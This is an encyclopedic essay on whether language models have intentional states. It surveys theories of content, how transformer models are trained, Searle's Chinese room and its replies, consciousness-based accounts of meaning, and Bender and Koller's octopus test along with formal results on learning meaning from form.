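# Whether AI can have intentional states: the debate over understanding and meaning in language models

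## Intentional states and how language models are trained

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a street map of South Bend is about the streets of South Bend. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality* that an iceberg is not about anything, though a belief can be about an iceberg. Mental states with this property, such as beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and intentions, are called intentional states. The term is medieval. Franz Brentano revived the idea in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomenon does. Most later philosophers have supposed that if intentionality is real, something physical must explain it, but they disagree about what.

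That disagreement now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce fluent sentences about rain and icebergs. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists dispute whether those sentences are about anything apart from what readers take them to mean, and whether anything in the models amounts to belief or understanding.

### Content, reference and error

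In this usage, "intentionality" has no special connection with intending to act. An intention to finish an article by the deadline has intentionality because it is about something, and so does a belief about last week. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, counts intentions as examples of intentionality "and nothing more".

The content of a state or sentence is what it is about as a whole, and so what would make it true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. Her belief is true if and only if that particular man is a Socialist, and she can hold it without ever having seen him. If she instead feared or hoped that he was a Socialist, she would be in a different state with the same content.

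Reference is the narrower relation between a word or inner state and the thing it picks out. The name "Jospin", for example, refers to Jospin. Two expressions can have the same reference but different content, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do, since they are true of exactly the same animals. A name can also have some sort of meaning without referring to anything. Speaks's example is "Zeus", which seems to name something but doesn't. The distinction matters for language models because some of their defenders argue that a model's words refer to real things, while others argue that the words have meaning whether or not they refer.

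Anything with this kind of true-or-false content can be wrong, and explaining how is the hard part. Smoke carries information about fire but is never mistaken. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a frog. Flies trigger a certain state in the frog's nervous system, and now and then a bee does too. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and responding to the bee would not be an error. Calling that response an error requires a standard by which the state ought to respond only to flies.

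The standard for what counts as a mistake is easy to find with artefacts, because it depends on the purposes of the people who built them and put them to work. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless slug. If the machine is moved to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas just as well, since they have the same weight and dimensions. There, a US quarter counts as a slug and accepting one is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

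### Original and derived intentionality

The drinks machine has derived intentionality: its states are about quarters only because people use them that way. Road signs and maps are the same, and so, on a common view, are written words. A deer on a metal plate warns of deer because a community of drivers has settled on that use. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself. Speaks defines it as intentionality that other intentional phenomena do not explain, and the usual candidates are thoughts. (Some authors write "intrinsic" for "original". *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency in language models, does so, and leaves open whether a purely physical process could have it. So the distinction does not by definition rule machines out.)

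In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland described a case that resembles a chatbot, in which a computer stores an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. A naive user might think another person was replying. The common reaction is that the system is still a reference book, and that any meaning in its answers is derived from the people who wrote it and the people who consult it. Dennett thinks this reaction gives human beings too much credit. A written shopping list has derived intentionality, and Dennett argues that a memorised list, stored in the brain, has exactly the same status. If he is right, it is no objection to a machine that its intentionality is only derived, since the same would be true of everyone. Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, reject this view. They hold that there is a fact about what a person means that does not depend on an interpreter.

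### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it replies: "The capital of Australia is Sydney." (It is Canberra.) People who argue over whether the chatbot "really means it" may have any of these in mind:

1. Does the sentence mean anything, beyond what the user reads into it?
2. Does anything inside the model represent Sydney, or Australia?
3. Does the chatbot believe that Sydney is the capital, want to be helpful, or intend to inform the user?
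4. Does it understand the question, or its own reply?

One can accept that a model's sentence has a meaning without accepting anything further about the model. If the model's reply is false, one might argue, it must mean something, because a meaningless string of letters can't be false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a cautious version of this view, asking only whether a model's words refer to things and not whether the model itself does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in discussing the philosopher Grindrod, who holds that a model's sentences have truth conditions because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the outside world. The paper argues that even if Grindrod is right about the sentences, nothing follows about whether the model has a mind.

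Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words even have meaning. On their view, words need a speaker's intentions to fix what they mean, and models have no such intentions, so the Sydney reply is strictly speaking neither true nor false. They add that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such strings, so the fact that chatbots are informative does not refute their view. If the screen had shown "Canberra", for example, the user could have learned the capital of Australia from it.

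Representing something is also different from having a belief about it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of some models are connected to the world in the way that representation requires, but they explicitly make no claim about understanding or any mental property. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think the evidence that models represent the world is strong, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. In the Sydney example, suppose the chatbot answers "Canberra" when the user rewords the question. The network might well contain states that stand for both cities, but it would be odd to say that it believes Sydney is the capital.

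Understanding is the least precise of the four notions. Searle argued in 1980 that a computer can follow rules for symbols without understanding any of them, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think he never explained what understanding is. If it means drawing the right inferences and handling follow-up questions, a chatbot can get Australia's capital wrong and still understand the word "capital". But answering every geography question correctly would not show that the chatbot understands the word if understanding requires a conscious grasp of meaning.

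### How a model produces a sentence

The plausible answers depend partly on where the sentence came from. A language model is an artificial neural network, a system of simple numerical units arranged in layers, with a weight on each connection. Developers set a measure of how well the model does a task, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the result, so nobody writes rules for the model. Most current models share one design, the transformer.

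Given the input "The cat sat on the", software first splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point the vector for "cat" is the same as in any other sentence. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a small network refines the result. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" starts out generic but can, some layers later, carry the information that "it" refers to the class.

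From the last vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In symbols, it estimates

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. "Mat" should come out high after "The cat sat on the", and "aardvark" low. The system selects one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. A chatbot's reply is the product of many such rounds.

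The weights stay fixed after training. The vectors are part of the network's activations, the temporary values it computes anew for each text. When Goldstein and Levinstein say that a model represents the world, they mean that its activations do.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers give the model a stretch of existing text and compare its prediction with the actual next token. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the model receives "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" and should give a high probability to "way". The usual measure of error, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 2.3 to about 0.7. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce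 the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more text.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026, reports that the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

Pre-training does not reward truth as such. If the author of a web page thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct prediction. Sceptics have emphasised this, and it is a fair reason for doubt about what such a model's internal states are about. But it does not show that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot do anything more sophisticated. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what happens inside it, and it ignores later training.

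### Fine-tuning, images and tools

A model fresh from pre-training continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training the same network further toward other goals. They usually start with curated examples of prompts and good responses. Next, either people (such as crowd workers hired by Anthropic) or another AI system compare several of the model's responses, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. A rater who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra will mark down a reply that says Sydney. Facts about Australia can thus affect the weights in a new way, through raters' judgments, and one of the main arguments for content in language models relies on this.

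Other fine-tuning replaces the rater with a program that checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Training then reinforces whatever the model did on successful attempts. Models trained this way typically write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Sathish and Ranjan (2026) state in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has improved models' long reasoning, particularly in coding and mathematics. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers skipped the curated examples and obtained strong reasoning from reinforcement learning alone.

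Much of the philosophical literature concerns systems that take in and produce only text. Many current models also accept images, which they encode as vectors just as they do words, and use tools such as web search. Sathish and Ranjan fine-tuned a small model that handles both text and images on only 5,000 questions about pictures. The training rewarded varied, well-formed search queries and penalised needless searches, and the model learned to check and filter the evidence it retrieved before answering. *Visual-RFT++* covers models that search the web repeatedly for an answer, or answer questions about an image by writing code to process it. The premise that these systems receive only text is therefore out of date. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a system's states with the world. Adding a camera gives a system more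 input but doesn't settle what makes any input count as being about something.

### Theories of where content comes from

Most of the theories that philosophers apply to language models predate them. According to conceptual role theories, a word or concept gets its content from its role in inference and its links to other concepts, both of which text records in abundance. Causal-historical theories hold that a name refers to whatever its history of use leads back to, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about the thing named. In theories of selected function, or teleosemantics, a state is about whatever it acquired the function of tracking through past selection or learning. Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them best explains its behavior, whatever its internal mechanism. Some philosophers think original content requires consciousness.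 On their view, a chatbot's training history or conversation could settle whether it has such content only if it also showed that the chatbot has experiences.

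## Searle's Chinese room and rule-following without understanding

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program of this kind could answer that he didn't, because it had a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980) answered them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that philosophers have argued about ever since.

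Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program thereby has a mind. He does not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### Inside the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked alone in a room. He receives a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify the Chinese symbols he should hand back. He understands the rules, but they identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes, which mean nothing to him.

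The people outside call the first batch of symbols a script, the second a story, and the third questions about the story. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". He knows none of this. With practice and improved rules, his answers become as good as a native Chinese speaker's. The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which he reads and answers as he normally would.

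To an outside reader, the answers in Chinese are as good as the answers in English. But the man in the room knows that the English story is about a hamburger, and he doesn't even know that the Chinese text is a story. He has carried out every step that a computer running the program would, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either. The English stories give the argument a case of real understanding to compare with, in the same person and with equally good answers.

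In 1980, no program could carry on the kind of conversation Searle imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Robert Damper, who in 2001 still dismissed the thought experiment as science fiction for that reason. That objection no longer applies, because language models can now hold such conversations.

### From form to content

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in steps. In slightly plainer words:

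1. Computer programs are formal. What defines them is the manipulation of symbols according to rules that make no reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, running a program neither constitutes having a mind nor suffices for it.

(He says "syntax" for form and "semantics" for content.)

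Premise 1 explains why the same program can run on very different machines, including, in one of Searle's examples, old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. A belief, by contrast, is defined by its content. People can express the belief that it is raining in English or Chinese, using symbols that look nothing alike.

The Chinese room is meant to support premise 3, that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics. Searle also imagines getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window finds that she can read them as stock-market predictions. The way the symbols are shuffled doesn't favour any of these interpretations over the others, so he thinks that whatever content the symbols have is derived from the people who interpret them.

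Most of the philosophical resistance is to premise 3. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) object that it already carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion. AI researchers wanted to find out whether the right symbol processing, with the right inputs and outputs, would produce thought, and the premise denies that it could. The Churchlands compare Searle's argument to an imagined objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic forces can't be sufficient for light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵ to be visible. The Churchlands don't believe that the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they think its apparent lack of understanding is very weak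 evidence about what symbol processing can do.

Searle replies that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists could investigate, whereas symbols as such can only bring about the program's next step. He regards premise 3 as a logical truth. If it is, the room only makes the premise more vivid, and the premise applies only to a program considered apart from any machine. A running computer is a physical system with causes and effects. David Chalmers made this point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are purely syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and therefore following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

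Searle has an answer to this objection too. According to strong AI, a machine's physical details are irrelevant, so anyone who appeals to them has abandoned strong AI. His answer works, but it has a drawback.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. It leaves open whether a particular computer, with its own history and links to the world, understands what it is doing. Searle accepts this, and writes that he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Applying the argument to a chatbot requires the further premise that the chatbot has nothing relevant to understanding beyond its program.

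### The systems reply

The most common objection is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook and the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. If someone insists that a subsystem inside the man now understands Chinese, Searle asks what evidence there is for it apart from the answers, since the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He also thinks the reply would attribute minds to too many things. A stomach processes information at some level of description, and nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

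Searle's memorising argument assumes that if a person doesn't understand Chinese, no part of that person does, which isn't obviously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Jack Copeland, who says that modules in the brain solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most people who catch them couldn't solve one. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, adds that if the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If those answers express anyone's understanding, it is that of someone with different memories and opinions, whom the program creates and who shares Searle's head. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

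None of this shows that there is a second mind. Searle can fairly say that his critics have described a possibility and given no reason to believe in it beyond the system's answers. But he was offering a refutation, which is incomplete if the man's ignorance is compatible with understanding elsewhere in the system. Searle's comparison with a stomach doesn't help him much either, because a stomach can't give different and suitable answers to different questions about a hamburger, however we label its contents.

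### The robot reply

If the computer were instead inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs, it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers.

Searle observes that the robot reply concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

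The first point is correct and is enough for his case against strong AI. The second is weaker. Jerry Fodor, whose 1980 response the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, agreed that a program isn't enough but objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. It doesn't follow that every link is wrong. If a state is about hamburgers because of its connection with them, the man needn't know about that connection, just as a frog needn't know about its optic nerve.

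Fodor admitted that he couldn't say which connections were right, and he later distanced himself from this version of the reply. Without an account of which connections are right, the robot reply gives a reason to think a machine might have contentful states but no way to tell which machines do.

### Water pipes and neurons

A third group of critics proposed a program that simulates each neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker reading the story. They argued that anyone who denies that the machine understands the story would also have to deny that the speaker does.

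Searle then has the man operate a system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows English instructions for which valves to turn, and the pipes produce answers in Chinese. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle says the pipes don't either. In his view, they copy the pattern of neuron firings but lack what matters, the brain's power to produce intentional states. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and Searle sees no reason to think that simulating understanding produces understanding.

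The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's verdict on the pipes, unlike his verdict on the room, rests on a feeling that plumbing can't understand things. It no longer rests on the man's own failure to understand, since he is now just helping the plumbing to work. It is also unclear whether understanding resembles rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing it had anything to do with chess. The moves would be real chess moves, and an opponent could really lose. If understanding is more like playing chess than like raining, a good enough simulation of it would be an instance of it.

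Another worry is that this reasoning would deny understanding to brains. Neurons respond to chemical signals, and as Churchland and Churchland put it, no neuron in one's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of receiving neurotransmitters and releasing them to its neighbours. The neurons would wrongly think it absurd that all this activity could add up to someone who understood English.

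The numbered version of Searle's argument doesn't make the same mistake. Searle accepts that brains run programs, but he thinks they understand because of their other causal properties, so his conclusion doesn't imply that brains lack understanding. But the picture that makes the room so persuasive does encourage the mistake. The reader looks inside, finds only parts that don't understand, and concludes that there is no understanding there. The same reasoning about a brain would give the wrong answer. Searle can reply that we already know brains understand and don't know this about computers. That is a good reason to be uncertain about computers, but not to conclude, as he does, that their understanding is zero.

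Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out an odd consequence of Searle's view in 1980. If surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that responded to every input just as the cells did, you would go on talking exactly as you do now. But if the chips lacked the brain's special powers, at some stage you would stop meaning anything by what you said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether you would notice, and if so, when.

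### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's team wrote the restaurant script by hand, whereas a language model learns its rules in training. Churchland and Churchland argued in 1990 that trained networks escape Searle's argument. They said that such a network transforms one vector into another, and that following rules about symbols is at most one of the skills it might learn.

Searle responded with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of a node or connection in a network. None of them knows a word of Chinese. And any computation that many people can do in parallel, one person can do step by step, so the gym reduces to the room. (The Churchlands worked out that a gym on the scale of a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody did assemble it, they thought the default assumption should be that it could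 think.)

Searle's point about computation holds for language models. Given enough paper and an enormous amount of time, the man in the room could do a model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Using learned weights instead of a rulebook therefore doesn't change what he knows, though it does change what the room contains.

*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in the newsletter Nonzero, argues that language models differ from Searle's room because they represent words as vectors. On a graph of animals with deadliness on one axis and speed on the other, a tiger might be at (10, 10), a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a scorpion at (5, 2). With thousands more dimensions, a word's position can capture much of what people know about the thing it names, and words with similar meanings end up close together, with "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree". A language model builds such a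 map in training and uses it to produce its answers. The essay argues that neither Searle's man nor his rulebook has such a map, because the rulebook contains only instructions for turning one string of squiggles into another. On this view, models have semantics as well as syntax, and Searle's argument fails.

This is a fair criticism of how many readers picture the rulebook, as something close to Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to everything. It is less fair to Searle, because Schank's programs already contained a stored description of restaurants and Searle meant his argument to cover any program. He could also object that the map only relates words to other words, like Harnad's dictionary, and that numbers are as open to reinterpretation as squiggles. Nonzero anticipates the first objection and points to models that accept images, which can identify an apple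 in front of a phone's camera. But this repeats the robot reply, and Searle would again call the camera's output more symbols.

The complaint about reinterpretation gets harder to sustain as the map grows.

A handful of symbols could stand for almost anything, but an alternative interpretation of tens of thousands of words has to preserve all the distances between them. A logician can always construct one artificially, though it is hard to think of a natural subject other than the actual one that would fit. Conceptual role theorists would say that these relations already give the words content.

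Learning might matter in a second way that Searle's premises don't exclude. If teleosemantics is right, two machines could run the same program but differ in content because only one had the right history. Premise 3 would then be true, since form alone wouldn't determine content, but the trained machine would still have content.

### Causal powers and consciousness

Searle holds that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or the production of milk. Brains cause minds, and he infers from this that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He uses thirst as his model. Certain kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, triggered by the peptide angiotensin II. He expects thoughts to have specific biological causes too, though he admits that science knows little about them. He allows that something other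 than living tissue, such as silicon, might cause a mind, for all anyone knows, but it would have to do so through its physical powers and not merely by running a program.

It is hard to say which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland note that brains can also smell bad when they rot and turn yellow with horseradish peroxidase, powers an artificial mind presumably wouldn't need. They describe an artificial retina that Carver Mead's group at Caltech built, with circuits based on a cat's retina. It contains no neurochemicals, but it responds to real light with output much like the real organ's. They add that it doesn't see anything, because it has no brain to send its output to. Perhaps the power that matters is processing information in a certain pattern, in which case a computer might have it. The Chinese room argument rules this out only if one already accepts that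 information processing isn't enough.

Searle gradually came to connect what the room lacks with consciousness. His 1980 article mentions consciousness only in passing, but by 2010 he was describing the room as a demonstration that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his later view, a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. A sleeping person's beliefs can still have it, because they could become conscious later. Terry Horgan similarly concluded in 2013 that original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character that is itself about something. On the strongest version of this idea, conscious experience is the source of all original intentionality.

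This would explain why Searle gives so much weight to how things seem to the man in the room. It also exposes him to an objection from Daniel Dennett, who accused him of confusing the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness of* meaning can't. If a system can have contentful states without being aware of them, the man's sense that he understands nothing doesn't prove that there is no understanding. If it can't, whether chatbots understand depends mainly on whether they are conscious, rather than on whether they manipulate symbols by following rules.

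A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges the link between understanding and consciousness. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly answer 12. But as you heard the question, you had the conscious experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and gave the right answer anyway. Many people would rather say that you understood it and had a strange experience. A defender of Searle could reply that the case isn't really possible, because an experience so detached from everything else you do wouldn't be an experience of understanding.

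### Masi, Krzanowski and the Sassoli de Bianchis

*Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi 2024, revised for publication in May 2026) takes up the dispute using language models as the example. Masi grants that models have what he calls operational semantics, a competence with words that human feedback, images or a robot body might improve. But he thinks none of these explains why a symbol should mean anything *to* the system. He argues that this intrinsic kind of meaning plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness, the sort of experience involved in seeing red or having a toothache.

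One of Masi's illustrations is the drawing that can look like a vase or like two faces. Because the ink doesn't change, he argues convincingly that the significance must come from a mind that organises it, but this doesn't show that the *conscious* part of the mind does the organising. In people, the switch comes with a change in experience, and the example doesn't show whether an unconscious system could make the same switch. Masi also mentions models' weaknesses in common-sense reasoning, but his thesis would be no weaker if a model reasoned perfectly.

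In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) asks what would follow if a model *were* conscious. In his thought experiment, a person copies hieroglyphs consciously, with a goal and a procedure, but the marks may still have no content for the copyist that could be correct or incorrect. So even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its words. He thinks it would also need some commitment to getting things right, which training on probable text doesn't provide by itself.

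The man in the Chinese room is fully conscious but doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The thought experiment therefore also shows that consciousness isn't sufficient for understanding, though people seldom use it that way. Krzanowski and Masi can both still be right, since consciousness can be necessary without being sufficient. Horgan's view is also consistent with the example, because it requires experience with a content of its own, and an experience of copying shapes isn't an experience of reading them. But the example does show that evidence that a model is conscious isn't enough to conclude that it means what its sentences say.

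In *Understanding without Consciousness* (February 2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding doesn't require consciousness. They separate structural meaning, the network of relations among concepts, from phenomenal access to meaning, the experience of grasping it. Humans have both, and they argue that language models have the first. They agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, but attribute this to its primitive rulebook, which has fixed rules and no model of how concepts relate in different contexts. A system that has learned those relations can translate an unpublished poem in the style of another poet, which they count as unconscious understanding.

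Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi support the separation with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns something. They say that she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood, but no new meaning. A philosopher who agrees with Masi would say that she only now fully grasps what "red" means. Even if Mary gains no new meaning, she was conscious all along and had a lifetime of other experiences to help her make sense of her textbooks.

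Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi's example from mathematics is more persuasive. Once Évariste Galois had the notion of a group, it had many consequences that nobody had yet thought of, so the structure of a concept can extend well beyond anyone's experience of it. Saying that a system understands a concept because it tracks that structure is a further step. They take it by arguing that if a system reproduces every behaviour we associate with understanding, we have no independent standard for calling it a simulation. Searle thought he had such a standard in the difference between how the English and Chinese stories seem to the man who answers questions about both.

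## The octopus test and learning from text alone

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules that someone else wrote, whereas a language model has to learn from text. The thought experiment leaves open whether anyone could learn what words mean by studying only other words.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* that meaning can't be learned from text alone. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters the learner has to look up, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. An English speaker might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have with ancient scripts, because they already know a language and have some idea of what people write about. But someone with no first language seems to have no chance, since nothing in the dictionary connects the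 character for "horse" with a horse.

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a machine's symbols could mean something by themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it differs from Searle's problem. Harnad asks what would make the symbols meaningful, whether or not the machine understands anything. His proposed solution was to link a machine's basic symbols to its senses through neural networks that learn to sort sensory input into categories. Once a machine had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra it saw.

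### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Thirty years later, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for "natural language understanding". In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

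When A makes small talk about her day, the octopus can reply much as B used to, because these exchanges are mostly social and a reply only has to fit the conversation.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went and what could be better. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mango", and that B used to respond to such messages with praise. It therefore congratulates A on a cool idea. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that if she is, she alone gave the reply its meaning.

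Finally, an angry bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail, since a useful answer requires some ingenuity and knowledge of which things in the world the words stand for. When they gave A's question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

### Meaning as a relation to intentions

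Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a particular window, which is an object outside language. The listener understands by working out that intent from the expression.

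A body of text contains only expressions, or "form", and not the intents they are paired with. A learner who sees only form has no way to test a guess about the intents, so Bender and Koller call reconstructing them from form alone "hopeless". They accept that a model can learn something useful from text, such as that coconuts and mangoes have a lot in common, but they regard this as an incomplete reflection of meaning.

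The argument moves too quickly from what text contains to what a learner could infer from it. Astronomers learned what stars are made of by studying starlight, even though the light contains none of those materials. What people write depends on what they want to say and on what the world is like, so a good enough learner might be able to infer something about both from the text. How much it could infer is partly a mathematical question.

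### Sums and a secret number

Bender and Koller's other main example is a model trained on a huge collection of computer programs but not on the results of running them. They argue that it couldn't learn to work out what a program does. Critics replied that programmers put tests in their code, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Since programmers mostly write tests that should pass, these lines are evidence of what the other lines do. Similarly, a reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can infer that the two descriptions refer to the same animal, if people usually write what is true.

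In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such clues. The learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, and it finds out whether the two have the same value there, but it never sees the values. It succeeds if it can represent every expression internally in a way that lets it correctly judge whether any two are equal in any context.

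Suppose a language contains only whole numbers and sums, such as 4, 2+2 and 1+3. To find a code for 2+2, the learner goes through all strings of digits and plus signs in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals 2+2. The first string to get a "yes" is 4, which becomes the code. The search for 1+3 also stops at 4, so both sums get the same code, while 2+3 gets a different one. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with. Merrill and colleagues prove that this works for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. They call such languages strongly transparent.

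Python isn't strongly transparent, since x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues show that the clues can then be insufficient, using short Python programs that define a function, leq(). It checks whether a number n, written in the program, is less than M, which is the same in every program. The learner doesn't know M, which may be infinite. If M is infinite, leq() always equals True. If M is 1,000, leq() equals True for every n up to 999 and False from then on. Suppose the learner tries many values of n, the largest of them 5,000, and each time finds that leq() equals True. M could be infinite or 5,001. The same doubt would remain after any finite number of questions, so no learner can find codes that are right for every possible M.

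This is weaker evidence against language models than it may seem. The learner fails only because it must be right for every n, however large. If n can't exceed a million, a learner that keeps halving the range needs only about 20 questions. A person who ran the programs and watched the results would do no better, since no finite number of runs can distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. The obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which isn't unique to learning from text. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code.

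The positive result is limited, because the learner discovers that 2+2 equals 1+3 but could do so without knowing that these are numbers. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of what words refer to in the world, a system with only text can't grasp it directly. They ask whether such a system can behave as though it did.

The distinction between the two kinds of language also matters in practice. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained networks similar to GPT-2 on expressions from a strongly transparent language of logic. The networks learned to work out the expressions' values and compare them. They had more trouble when the researchers changed the language only by making the values depend on context.

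### Would anyone notice?

Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually reveal that it is an impostor. They also hold that its words mean nothing, whether or not anyone notices.

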